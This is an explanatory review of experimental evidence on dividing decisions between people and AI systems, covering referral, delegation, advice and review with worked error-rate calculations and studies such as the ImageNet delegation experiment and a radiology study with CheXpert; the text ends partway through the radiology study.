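# Does evidence on human-AI delegation support human review of deployed AI over full automation?

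## What complementarity, delegation and human review mean

Human–AI delegation is the division of decisions between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For example, a hospital can let software read its scans and refer the doubtful ones to a radiologist, or a software firm can let an AI agent rewrite its code and have an engineer approve each change. Researchers have tested such divisions of labour in several hundred experiments, and the results are relevant to the choice between human-in-the-loop oversight and full automation. Human-in-the-loop oversight is any arrangement in which a person can change an AI's decision. Under full automation, the AI's decision takes effect without anyone examining the individual case.

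Supporters and opponents of human review cite the same experiments. Much of their disagreement is about complementarity, which exists when a person and an AI together perform better than either does alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies, that AI agents must stay under human supervision and pass ambiguous decisions to experts, partly because people and machines have complementary strengths. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind treat complementarity as a goal for the oversight of advanced AI. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *When Humans Add Negative Value*. Citing a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, he writes that the human-in-the-loop paradigm "must die or be drastically reduced".

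Some of this disagreement comes from the concept of complementarity itself. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, distinguish complementarity between tasks from complementarity within a task. Between tasks, the AI is better at some cases and people are better at others, so the best plan is to automate the AI's cases. Within a task, the two contribute different things to the same case, so they should work on it together. In their image-classification data, the best allocation gave the easy images to the AI alone and the hard ones to people alone, and had the two work jointly where their abilities were close. Complementarity can therefore be a reason to remove people from most of the work.

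### Five arrangements

The experiments also differ in who does what, and a result from one arrangement need not hold in another.

In **referral**, the AI, or a rule applied to its confidence score, hands a case to a person. For example, a bank's cheque reader may send illegible handwriting to a clerk. In **human delegation**, a person chooses which cases to hand to the AI, as when a translator gives routine letters to a translation program and keeps the contracts. In **advice**, the person sees the AI's answer and then makes the decision, like a driver who looks at a suggested route before choosing a road. In **review**, the AI decides or proposes an action and a person approves, corrects or blocks it. An email program that drafts replies for its user to check before sending is one example. In **monitoring**, the AI acts continuously while a person watches and can step in, like the owner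 of a robot lawnmower standing near the stop button.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the cases | Who sees whose answer | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | The AI, or a rule using its confidence | The person may or may not see the AI's answer | The person on referred cases, the AI on the rest |
| Human delegation | The person | Usually neither sees the other's answer | The AI on cases it receives, the person on the rest |
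| Advice | Nobody; the person decides every case | The person sees the AI's answer | The person |
| Review | A standing rule, often "every case" | The person sees the AI's decision or proposal | The person |
| Monitoring | Nobody; the person picks the moment to step in | The person sees the AI's actions as they happen | The person, if quick enough |

Advice and review look alike on a screen, but advice has no effect until a person decides, whereas a decision under review stands unless the reviewer objects. Real systems also mix the arrangements. For example, a clerk who receives a referred cheque may also see the software's best guess, and is then reviewing that guess.

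Whether people and AI perform better together can depend on who delegates and who gives the first opinion. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, reports an image-sorting experiment in which joint performance improved only when the AI passed work to people. Fortune (2025) described a study in which doctors and ChatGPT together made better diagnoses than either alone, but only when ChatGPT gave its opinion first. When the doctors went first, the pair did worse than ChatGPT alone.

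### The person alone and the AI alone as yardsticks

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the formal version of complementarity. Take a set of cases with known answers and measure the loss, or total error, of the person, the AI and the pair. Complementarity holds when

L(pair) < min{L(person), L(AI)}.

According to the paper, this definition has several limits. Applying it requires knowing the right answers, so nobody can use it at the moment of decision. It is purely relative, so a poor doctor and a poor program can satisfy it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. It also ignores the resources the collaboration requires. The paper adds that the work that brought complementarity into this field set full automation aside, because it dealt with settings where people keep responsibility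 for the final decision. That work therefore did not examine whether a person should be involved at all, which later arguments tend to overlook.

For that question, the pair should be compared with the AI alone, but many studies compare it with the person alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of experiments with generative AI, found that the pair beat the person alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average, across 1,955 measured effects from 451 experiments. The pair did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 standard deviations, but this figure comes from only 171 effects in 54 experiments, because about seven in eight experiments had not tested the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier analysis by the same three researchers that Nielsen cites,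 found this pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. It called an improvement on the person "human augmentation" and an improvement on both "human-AI synergy", which is another name for complementarity.

If radiologists do better with AI software than without it, a hospital has a reason to give them the software, but that improvement is not a reason to keep the radiologists. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 85%. The person gains 15 percentage points by using the AI, but the pair is still 5 points less accurate than the AI alone.

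The shortfall of 0.35 is weaker support for automation than it first appears, because it is measured against the better of the person and the AI, and sometimes that is the person. If the person is right 90% of the time, the AI 80% and the pair 85%, the pair lacks complementarity, but full automation is still the worst of the three options. Complementarity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the pair to beat the AI. The shortfall is also an average over very different arrangements, and results varied widely. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrank it to 0.20. Pairs that divided the work into separate sub-tasks tended to do better, though Vaccaro and colleagues call that comparison exploratory.

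*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model that helps explain why the two yardsticks give different results. In the model, a person combines their own information with an AI's recommendation. The benefit equals the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. The model attributes this penalty to correlation neglect, as when a doctor treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence although both relied on the same blood test, and so counts the test twice.

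How much this matters depends on how much the two sources overlap. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps the doctor, but once the AI is good enough, it does better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the doctor worse, a better one helps, and a still better one should decide alone. With heavy overlap, the pair is never the best option. In all three cases full automation is eventually best, but this assumes that the AI keeps improving while people keep using it as badly as before.

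Human oversight can also be effective without achieving complementarity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, and describes three increasingly demanding forms of effectiveness. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Only the third form, synergy, extends to the person and the AI together outperforming either one alone.

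### When review lowers the error count

What a reviewer adds can be worked out from three quantities. Call the AI's error rate p. The catch rate, d, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of the AI's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. After review, two kinds of error remain: AI errors that got through, and correct decisions that the reviewer spoiled. Their combined rate is

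p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f.

Without review, the error rate is p, so review reduces errors only if pd is greater than (1 − p)f, meaning that it removes more errors than it creates. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call these two quantities "opportunity" and "risk" in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They compared committees of three raters with one AI model on 3,957 safety-related questions. The committee was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of them, while the model was right and the committee wrong on 15.5%. Letting the committee overrule the model every time would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, even though the committee could have corrected more than a third of the model's errors.

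The condition becomes hard to meet when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of 10,000 cases, so it makes 100 errors on its own. A reviewer who checks every case, catches half the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions would leave 50 errors and add 99, for a total of 149. If the AI instead refers only 500 cases, which contain 60 of its errors, the same reviewer would miss 30 of them and wrongly override about 4 of the 440 correct decisions. Adding the 40 errors in cases that weren't referred brings the total to about 74.

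| Policy | AI errors left | Wrong overrides | Total errors | Total if an AI error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Review of all 10,000 cases | 50 | 99 | 149 | 599 |
| Referral of 500 cases | 70 | about 4 | about 74 | about 704 |

Full review becomes the best policy in the last column, where an uncorrected AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override. That might be the case when the error is a missed tumour and the override leads to an unnecessary second scan. With these rates, full review beats no review once an AI error is about twice as harmful as a wrong override, and it beats referral once the ratio passes roughly five. People who accept the same accuracy figures can therefore disagree about human review because they disagree about that ratio.

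The figures in this example are invented and leave out reviewers' time. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes a fuller rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, which weighs the size of the possible loss against the cost of review. Lonkar also lists an outcome that the formula leaves out, in which the reviewer cannot settle the case and escalates it. The formula also doesn't cover fairness and accountability, which the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts among the aims of effective oversight.

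### Where the rates come from

Referral did well in the example because 5% of the cases contained 60% of the errors. Picking out such cases requires some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong, usually the system's confidence. Jain and colleagues ran a fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement among its valid answers as a confidence score. When the score was 0.62 or lower, they used human answers instead. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, but they chose the cut-off because it was among the best on those same sentences.

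Researchers often judge such scores by calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated system reports 80% confidence, its answers are right 80% of the time. But even perfectly calibrated scores may not help identify which cases to refer. An AI that is right 99% of the time and reports 99% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its wrong answers the same score as its right ones. Shi and colleagues caution that better calibration does not necessarily identify more errors.

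Face recognition research provides some measured values for the catch rate and the false override rate. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers...*, showed pairs of photographs to 801 untrained reviewers. Some pairs were false matches made by commercial algorithms, and others showed the same person. The reviewers rejected between 79% and about 91% of the false matches, but they also failed to accept a third of the true ones. At those rates, reviewing every match would reduce the total number of errors only if more than a quarter of the algorithm's matches were false. The threshold is surely lower in everyday use, because the true pairs were among those the algorithms had found hardest to match, and each reviewer saw three times as many false pairs as true ones, which may have encouraged a verdict of "different people". Even below the threshold,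 an agency might accept the extra errors if it fears a wrongful arrest far more than a repeated identity check.

Reviewers in that study had their lowest catch rate at the strictest security setting, where the algorithm makes the fewest false matches. The false matches that remain show people who look very alike, so they are hard for reviewers to catch too. This means p and d can fall together, and a catch rate measured on last year's system may overstate the share of errors reviewers catch in this year's.

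Seeing the AI's work can also lower the catch rate. Shi and colleagues found that committees working unaided were right on 36.7% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 20.6% for committees that saw the AI's candidate answers. The researchers do not present the difference as a proven effect of the assistance.

Reviewers can also notice an error without acting on it, and a catch rate based on what they flag would not measure this. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos, then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately falsified, and could revise their own. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the sound scores, but they changed their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a sound score (17%).

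## An image-sorting experiment in which the direction of delegation decided the result

Delegation between people and AI helps when whoever hands over cases picks the ones they would get wrong. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (*Information Systems Research*, 2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared AI referral to people with human delegation to the AI on the same pictures, in four studies with nearly 1,500 paid online workers. Accuracy was ten percentage points higher than the AI's alone when the AI referred cases to people, and three points lower when people delegated to the AI.

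### One hundred pictures

The researchers took 100 pictures of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. For each picture, participants chose among ten labels, of which one was correct, and could look at 13 example photographs for each label. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It gives each label a score that can be used to estimate the chance that the label is right. It labelled 77 of the 100 pictures correctly and its top scores averaged 0.769, so the scores were accurate on average.

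In August 2018 the researchers recruited 449 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first group, 149 people sorted the pictures alone. In the second, 154 people could delegate any picture to the AI. They knew how accurate the AI was but never saw its answers, and they earned five cents for each correct answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. The other 146 people were in the referral group.

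People in the referral group did the same task as those working alone. They sorted all 100 pictures without seeing the AI's answers or knowing about any referral. The researchers calculated the result afterwards by pairing each person's answers with the AI's. They used the person's answer if the AI's top score for a picture was below 0.717, and the AI's answer otherwise. They set this cut-off at the average accuracy of the people working alone, so the rule handed over a picture whenever the AI's estimated chance of being right was lower than an average person's.

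| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| Human delegation | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| Referral | 87.0% |
| Ceiling (either the person or the AI is right) | 89.9% |

A perfect division of the pictures would have been 12.9 points more accurate than the AI alone. Referral gained 10.0 of those points, or about 78%. People who could delegate scored just over two points higher than people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

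Referral helped with almost any human partner. Only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone, even though some of the people were poor at the task. The choice of cut-off mattered little, since every value between 0.65 and 0.81 gave an accuracy above 84%.

The ceiling also shows how much the two sides' errors overlapped. The AI got 23 pictures wrong, and an average person working alone was right on about 13 of them. The same person was wrong on about 18 of the 77 pictures that the AI got right. Letting people decide everything would therefore have corrected about 13 errors and added about 18. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when committees overruled a model on safety questions. Referral kept most of the corrections and avoided most of the new errors, because the AI's low scores were mostly on pictures where it did badly.

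### Why people delegated badly

Human delegation could in principle have reached the same maximum performance. People only had to hand over the pictures they would get wrong, which could not add errors, however poor the AI was. Fügener and colleagues considered three reasons why this did not happen. People might not have thought of a good strategy, might not have wanted to use the AI, or might have misjudged which pictures they could identify.

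The second study tested these explanations on 453 new workers, who rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. A baseline group could delegate freely. Another group was advised to delegate every picture they rated below 4. For a third group, the software applied that rule automatically.

| Group | Pictures delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Strategy explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
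| Strategy enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Advice and enforcement more than doubled delegation but raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. Neither group's accuracy differed reliably from the AI's 77.0%, so even the best human delegation only matched full automation.

The researchers blame people's limited ability to tell which of their own answers are right. They measured a picture's difficulty by how many people in the first study had identified it unaided. On the 59 easier pictures, people delegated more as difficulty rose. On the 41 hard ones, neither delegation nor stated certainty was related to difficulty. Average certainty was about 2.8 for a picture that one person in five could identify and about 2.9 for one that two in three could identify. People did delegate the pictures they felt least sure about, which was sensible, but their certainty was a poor guide to difficulty.

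This explanation is correct but incomplete, because the participants had some sense of when they were wrong. In the baseline group, the answers people kept were right 43% of the time at certainty 1, 52% at certainty 2, 68% at certainty 3 and 87% at certainty 4. It seems that someone who is right on 87% of the pictures they feel sure of could do a lot to improve the results of an AI that is right on 77%.

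The trouble is that the AI was also good at those pictures. A pair can beat the AI only through the pictures that the person answers:

accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the AI alone = k(h − a).

Here k is the share of pictures the person answers, and h and a are the accuracies of the person and the AI on those same pictures. In the enforced group k was 66.5% and the left-hand side was half a point, so people were less than one point more accurate than the AI on the pictures they said they were certain about. The researchers suspect that some people overstated their certainty to keep pictures. But people also tend to be certain about easy pictures, and most of those were easy for the AI too.

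When the AI referred pictures to people, the same formula has to produce ten points. If the AI referred a third of the pictures, for example, people must have been 30 points more accurate than the AI on those pictures. The pair benefits from a signal that identifies the cases where one side is more accurate, and the AI's uncertainty did this much better than people's confidence.

### Feedback and blurred pictures

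In February 2021 the researchers tried to improve workers' self-knowledge through feedback. Of 289 workers who could delegate, about half saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every picture. The feedback made no measurable difference. Accuracy was 54.4% with feedback and 53.4% without, and workers delegated about 12% of the pictures in both groups.

Accuracy was far lower than in 2018, which Fügener and colleagues attribute to careless work on Mechanical Turk during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the result is weak evidence about attentive professionals. It also casts some doubt on the conclusion that people were not reluctant to use the AI, because the median participant delegated only one picture in a hundred even though workers would have earned more by delegating everything. Participants may have been reluctant, or they may have clicked through without considering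 the option to delegate.

The last study reduced the resolution of the pictures to test whether referral would still work on pictures harder than the AI's training data. The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%. People alone were right 48.1% of the time, and those who could delegate were right 51.2% of the time. Referral, again computed afterwards, reached about 63% with a cut-off of 0.50. The researchers identified that cut-off as the best one after seeing the results, but it is close to the people's average accuracy, which the original rule would have used. Referral beat both the people and the AI at every cut-off below 0.95, so the scores were still useful on pictures that the AI often got wrong.

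### Whether direction itself matters

The two groups in the first study differed in more than the direction of delegation, so these results don show that cases should go from AI to people rather than the reverse. The AI's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy than people's confidence was to theirs. The AI also referred cases using a fixed cut-off, which the researchers had set knowing how accurate people were on average, while people delegated as they pleased.

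In the second study's enforced group, as in referral, a fixed rule based on confidence decided which images were delegated, which removes one of these differences. The group still fell almost ten points short of referral, so the lack of a rule was not the main problem.

The direction of delegation could not by itself have affected accuracy in this experiment. Nobody saw anyone else's answer, so accuracy depended only on which pictures the person answered and which the AI answered. "The AI should delegate" therefore means that the side whose confidence better predicts its own errors should delegate. In 2018 that side was an image classifier working on the kind of pictures it had been trained on. Other systems do not automatically have this advantage, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had to compare 39 ways of estimating an AI's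 confidence.

### Referral when people know about it

Calculating the effect of referral afterwards assumes that people answer a referred case as they would any other. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* by asking people whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. On the data used to set the referral rule, the AI was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%. The researchers chose a rule that referred about 1% of the photographs, which would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to at most 3.

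Bondi and colleagues then showed 80 referred photographs to each of 198 online participants, choosing them so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants were right on 58.4% when they knew nothing about the AI's role, and on 61.9% when a message said that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made people concentrate harder. They also found that showing the AI's answer lowered accuracy, a problem that arises when people take an AI's advice or review its output.

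Knowing about a referral can also increase errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who learned that an AI had withheld its prediction made significantly more false negative errors. According to a review by Wang and colleagues, a study by Hemmer and colleagues found that delegation by an AI improved both performance and satisfaction whether or not people knew of it. The results computed by Fügener and colleagues could therefore be higher or lower than those a live system would achieve.

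However, live referral can beat full automation. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested live referral with real participants in a fact-checking task and found a significant improvement, though they had predicted a gain of less than two points.

The wildlife study also shows that people may add little. On referred photographs that the AI had got wrong, participants who could not see its answer were right 50.5% of the time, no better than a coin toss. In the ImageNet experiment, by contrast, people choosing from ten labels correctly identified more than half of the images the AI had got wrong. Even when an AI correctly flags a case as uncertain, referring it may not improve the result if the person finds it just as hard.

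### Helping people delegate

If people delegate badly because they misjudge which cases they handle better than the AI, better information might help. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 240 people in the United States. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation and working hours. Each participant first decided which of twelve cases to delegate, then answered all twelve, including the delegated ones.

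One group received no extra information. A second could look up how income varied with each attribute, such as the share of high earners in an occupation. A third could look up how accurate the AI was for different values of each attribute, and a fourth could look up both. The fourth group did significantly better than the first, by 7.2 percentage points. The second group did 1.7 points better than the first and the third did 2.5 points better, but neither difference was significant.

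The fourth group did not delegate significantly more cases than the first, so most of its advantage probably came from choosing better which cases to delegate. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people need both kinds of information, because the income data helps them assess their own chances of being right and the accuracy data helps them assess the AI's. This agrees with the formula above, in which only the difference between the two matters. But the income data may also have improved people's own predictions, so some of the gain may not have come from delegation. The fourth group was also compared with people who delegated without the information, which leaves open whether it did better than the AI alone.

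Another approach is to change the AI. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, model a person who decides what to hand over and does not check the result. One of their examples is a shopping agent. The user knows what they want and how urgently, while the agent knows the state of the market. Purchases that differ only in market conditions look the same to the user, so they form a single category, and the user delegates either all of them or none. If P(C) is the frequency of category C, the expected loss of the pair is

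L(pair) = Σ P(C) × min{L(person in C), L(AI in C)}.

The minimum appears because the user hands over a category exactly when the AI does better there.

The paper illustrates this with a grid of 16 equally likely situations, four in each of the user's four categories. In one category the right answer is always 40, so the user gets it right every time. In the other three, it depends mainly on things only the AI can see. An AI built to perform best across all 16 situations has to compromise with the "always 40" cases, which it cannot recognise. An AI built only for the other twelve does not. Working through the grid gives these average squared errors, compared with 204 for the user alone:

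| How the AI is built | AI alone | User delegating to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Best across all 16 situations | 202 | 54.5 |
| Best on the 12 that the user hands over | 268 | 5.3 |

The second AI is worse on its own but ten times better as a partner. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the two kinds of partner can be arbitrarily large, and that finding the best design is computationally intractable in general. A designer can approximate the best design by repeatedly observing which cases people delegate and retraining the AI on those. In simulations, this method often came close to the best design, though it can also settle on a much worse one.

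In this model, human delegation never does worse than the human or the AI alone, but in the ImageNet experiment it did worse than the AI alone. The model assumes that people know which side is better in each category, perhaps from long experience, and the ImageNet participants did not know this. The model therefore suggests what delegation could achieve once people have learned the AI's strengths. It also suggests that an AI tuned to its users' habits may do badly on the cases they used to keep, so its record in the partnership is weak evidence of how it would perform if fully automated later.

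### What carries over to reviewing deployed AI

The ImageNet experiment is good evidence that an AI with informative confidence scores should not always decide alone, even when it is more accurate than people on average. The experiment does not support having people approve every decision, because its participants answered without seeing the AI's decisions.

The AI was also wrong on 23% of the pictures, so people had many errors to correct. A deployed system that is right 99% of the time, with scores that reflect that accuracy, would seldom fall below a cut-off of 0.717. The same rule would then refer almost no cases to people, which is close to full automation. Referring more cases would be justified only if the reviewers were more accurate than these workers, at least on the cases they receive.

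Every picture was worth five cents, and the rule ignored the cost of people's time. Both can be added. Suppose s is the AI's estimated chance of being right, h is the person's, L is the harm done by an error and c is the cost of a referral. Referring a case is worthwhile when (h − s)L is greater than c, or equivalently when

s < h − c/L.

If h is 0.717 and a referral costs $1, the cut-off is 0.617 when an error does $10 of harm and 0.716 when it does $1,000. Higher stakes justify more referral, but they never raise the cut-off above the person's own accuracy. This assumes that all errors in a case do equal harm. If they do not, a hospital might sensibly set a much higher cut-off for scans that the AI labels healthy than for those it labels suspicious.

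Setting any such cut-off also requires knowing how often people and the AI are right, which the researchers could measure because they had the correct label for every picture. A hospital may wait years to learn whether a scan was read correctly, and a benefits office may never learn that it wrongly refused an applicant. Without those answers, neither can easily tell whether the AI's scores have stopped being reliable.

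Fügener and colleagues note that referral "comes with a loss of human control", because the AI decides when to ask for help. They also see an advantage, since people would spend less time on routine pictures and more on interesting ones. But nobody looks at the cases the AI keeps, which include its confident errors. A person would have caught at most about three such errors per hundred pictures in this experiment, judging by the gap between referral and the ceiling. Referral based on the AI's own score cannot find those errors, however serious they are.

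## People who see the AI's answer before deciding

When the AI only advises, a person decides every case after seeing its answer, and could in principle correct the confident errors that referral misses. Researchers have tested this arrangement far more often than any other, and the results are disappointing on average.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the pooled analysis that Nielsen cites against human review. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone (effect size g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

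### What an effect size of −0.23 means

The letter g stands for Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the better party alone) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much individual participants' scores vary. Dividing by it lets researchers pool experiments that used different scales, such as accuracy, error or ratings of quality. A further correction adjusts for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that the pair scored 2.3 percentage points below the better party. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

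The better party was the person in 121 of the 370 comparisons, and this was sometimes also true for the later figure of 0.35. The paper's supplement also compares the pair with the AI alone, and the pair did better by 0.30, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.62. So the analysis Nielsen uses to argue for removing people found no average loss from including them.

That average is less reassuring than it sounds because it combines two very different situations. When the person was better alone, the pair beat the person by 0.46 and the AI by 2.20. When the AI was better alone, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. Few organisations would consider fully automating a task that their staff do better than the AI, so −0.54 is the more relevant figure for choosing between human involvement and full automation.

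Results also varied a lot within these groups. In 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks, the human-AI pair did better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text, the pair did better by 0.19. The creation figure comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that a person and an AI can divide the inspired and routine parts of creative work between them, whereas in most decision tasks each produces a complete answer and the person picks one. Medical diagnosis, benefit claims and approvals of an agent's actions are mostly decision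 tasks.

### Fake hotel reviews and birds

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, included in the pooled analysis, illustrates how much depends on whether people or the AI perform better alone. Participants saw a case and the AI's prediction, sometimes with a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. The interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same in each task.

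| Task | People alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone got 73 right, while people who saw its answers got 69 right, so they would have done better by accepting every prediction. They must have changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For example, if they corrected a fifth of the AI's 27 errors, they gained about five answers and lost about nine.

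People who are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question do little better than chance. If their errors are unrelated to the AI's, the AI is right in more than two out of three disagreements. To improve accuracy by overriding it, they would need further evidence that the particular prediction was wrong.

With the birds, people working with the AI scored 17 percentage points higher than the AI alone. They must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 answers (63%), and more if they also changed any correct answers to wrong ones.

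Malone's explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* is that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. But people who know birds well may simply already know the right answer in many of the cases the AI gets wrong. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which explanation is right. Under either, advice works less well the more the AI outperforms the people who receive it.

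### How much authority the meta-analysis has now

In more than 95% of the systems in the pooled analysis, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three of the 106 experiments, contributing four of the 370 comparisons, divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. On average, the pairs in those three experiments did better than either the person or the AI alone, by 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so this is weak evidence that dividing the work helps.

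The three experiments had little in common:

- Physical therapists reviewed an analysis of a patient and gave the AI feedback on it, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for therapists and 87% for the AI alone.
- An image classifier compared its own confidence with its estimate of a person's, kept the images on which it expected to do better and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
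- An AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 that people achieved by writing their own.

The classifier worked by referral, like the AI in the image-sorting experiment, and also beat both parties.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded how each experiment worked. Only two of the 370 comparisons tested the usual form of review for deployed AI, in which the system carries out its own decision unless a person vetoes it. In four, the AI chose when to offer advice. The −0.23 is therefore a finding about advice. It is weak evidence about referral and almost no evidence about review, although people on both sides of the debate cite it as if it applied to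 human involvement in general.

The experiments also differed from real jobs. All took place in a laboratory or online, participants had no other tasks, and the median number of cases was 30. Participants earned more for better performance in 141 comparisons and had no incentive in 88. The papers did not report incentives for the other 141.

Berger and colleagues are most concerned that participants had little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answers as they went. Human-AI pairs with this feedback tended to outperform the better of the two alone (+0.12), and pairs without it tended to do worse (−0.17), though neither figure clearly differs from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its predictions (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Explanations may help only once people have learned when the AI's explanations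 accompany right answers.

These are comparisons between different studies, and no experiment in the set varied only feedback. In the image-sorting experiment, feedback did not improve delegation. If feedback does help people use AI advice, it will help most where outcomes arrive quickly, as with failed software tests, and least where they take years or never arrive.

Another limitation is that the search ended in June 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared, so most of the systems were older classifiers. In 65 comparisons, the researchers simulated the AI. The average was −0.56 for papers from 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, but 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of advanced AI, notes that the later years show no overall effect in either direction.

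The evidence doesn't show that the problem is disappearing. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found a shortfall of 0.35 in an almost entirely different set of experiments. Still, the exact size of a gap measured on classifiers from 2021 can't be used to estimate the gap for a system deployed now. Splitting the results by whether the person or the AI was better alone is more useful than averaging them, because AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since 2023.

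A referee for *Nature Human Behaviour* raised a different objection, recorded in the journal's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that organisations keep people involved in bail decisions or radiology because they fear rare, severe errors, which average performance does not measure. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. The researchers agreed, and added to the paper that people may be worth including if they reduce rare but severe errors, even where the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average.

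The objection is sound, but it doesn't establish whether people catch such errors. The AI was wrong on 27% of the cases in the hotel and bird tasks, so those results don't show how well people spot errors that occur once in a thousand cases.

### Radiologists who could not use good advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied why experts make poor use of good advice. They first released their paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, in 2023 and revised it in August 2026. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from a pool of 324 at Stanford's hospitals.

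The radiologists read X-rays in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Most radiologists read different patients' X-rays in each condition. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 read X-rays from 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. In these two smaller groups, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI's predictions.

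The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability of each of several abnormalities from the image alone, so a radiologist who saw the patient's history had information that the AI did not. For instance, if an X-ray shows a cloudy patch, a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

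Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York. These radiologists read every case with its history, and an abnormality counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. The main results held under several other definitions of correctness, including one that kept only the clear-cut cases.

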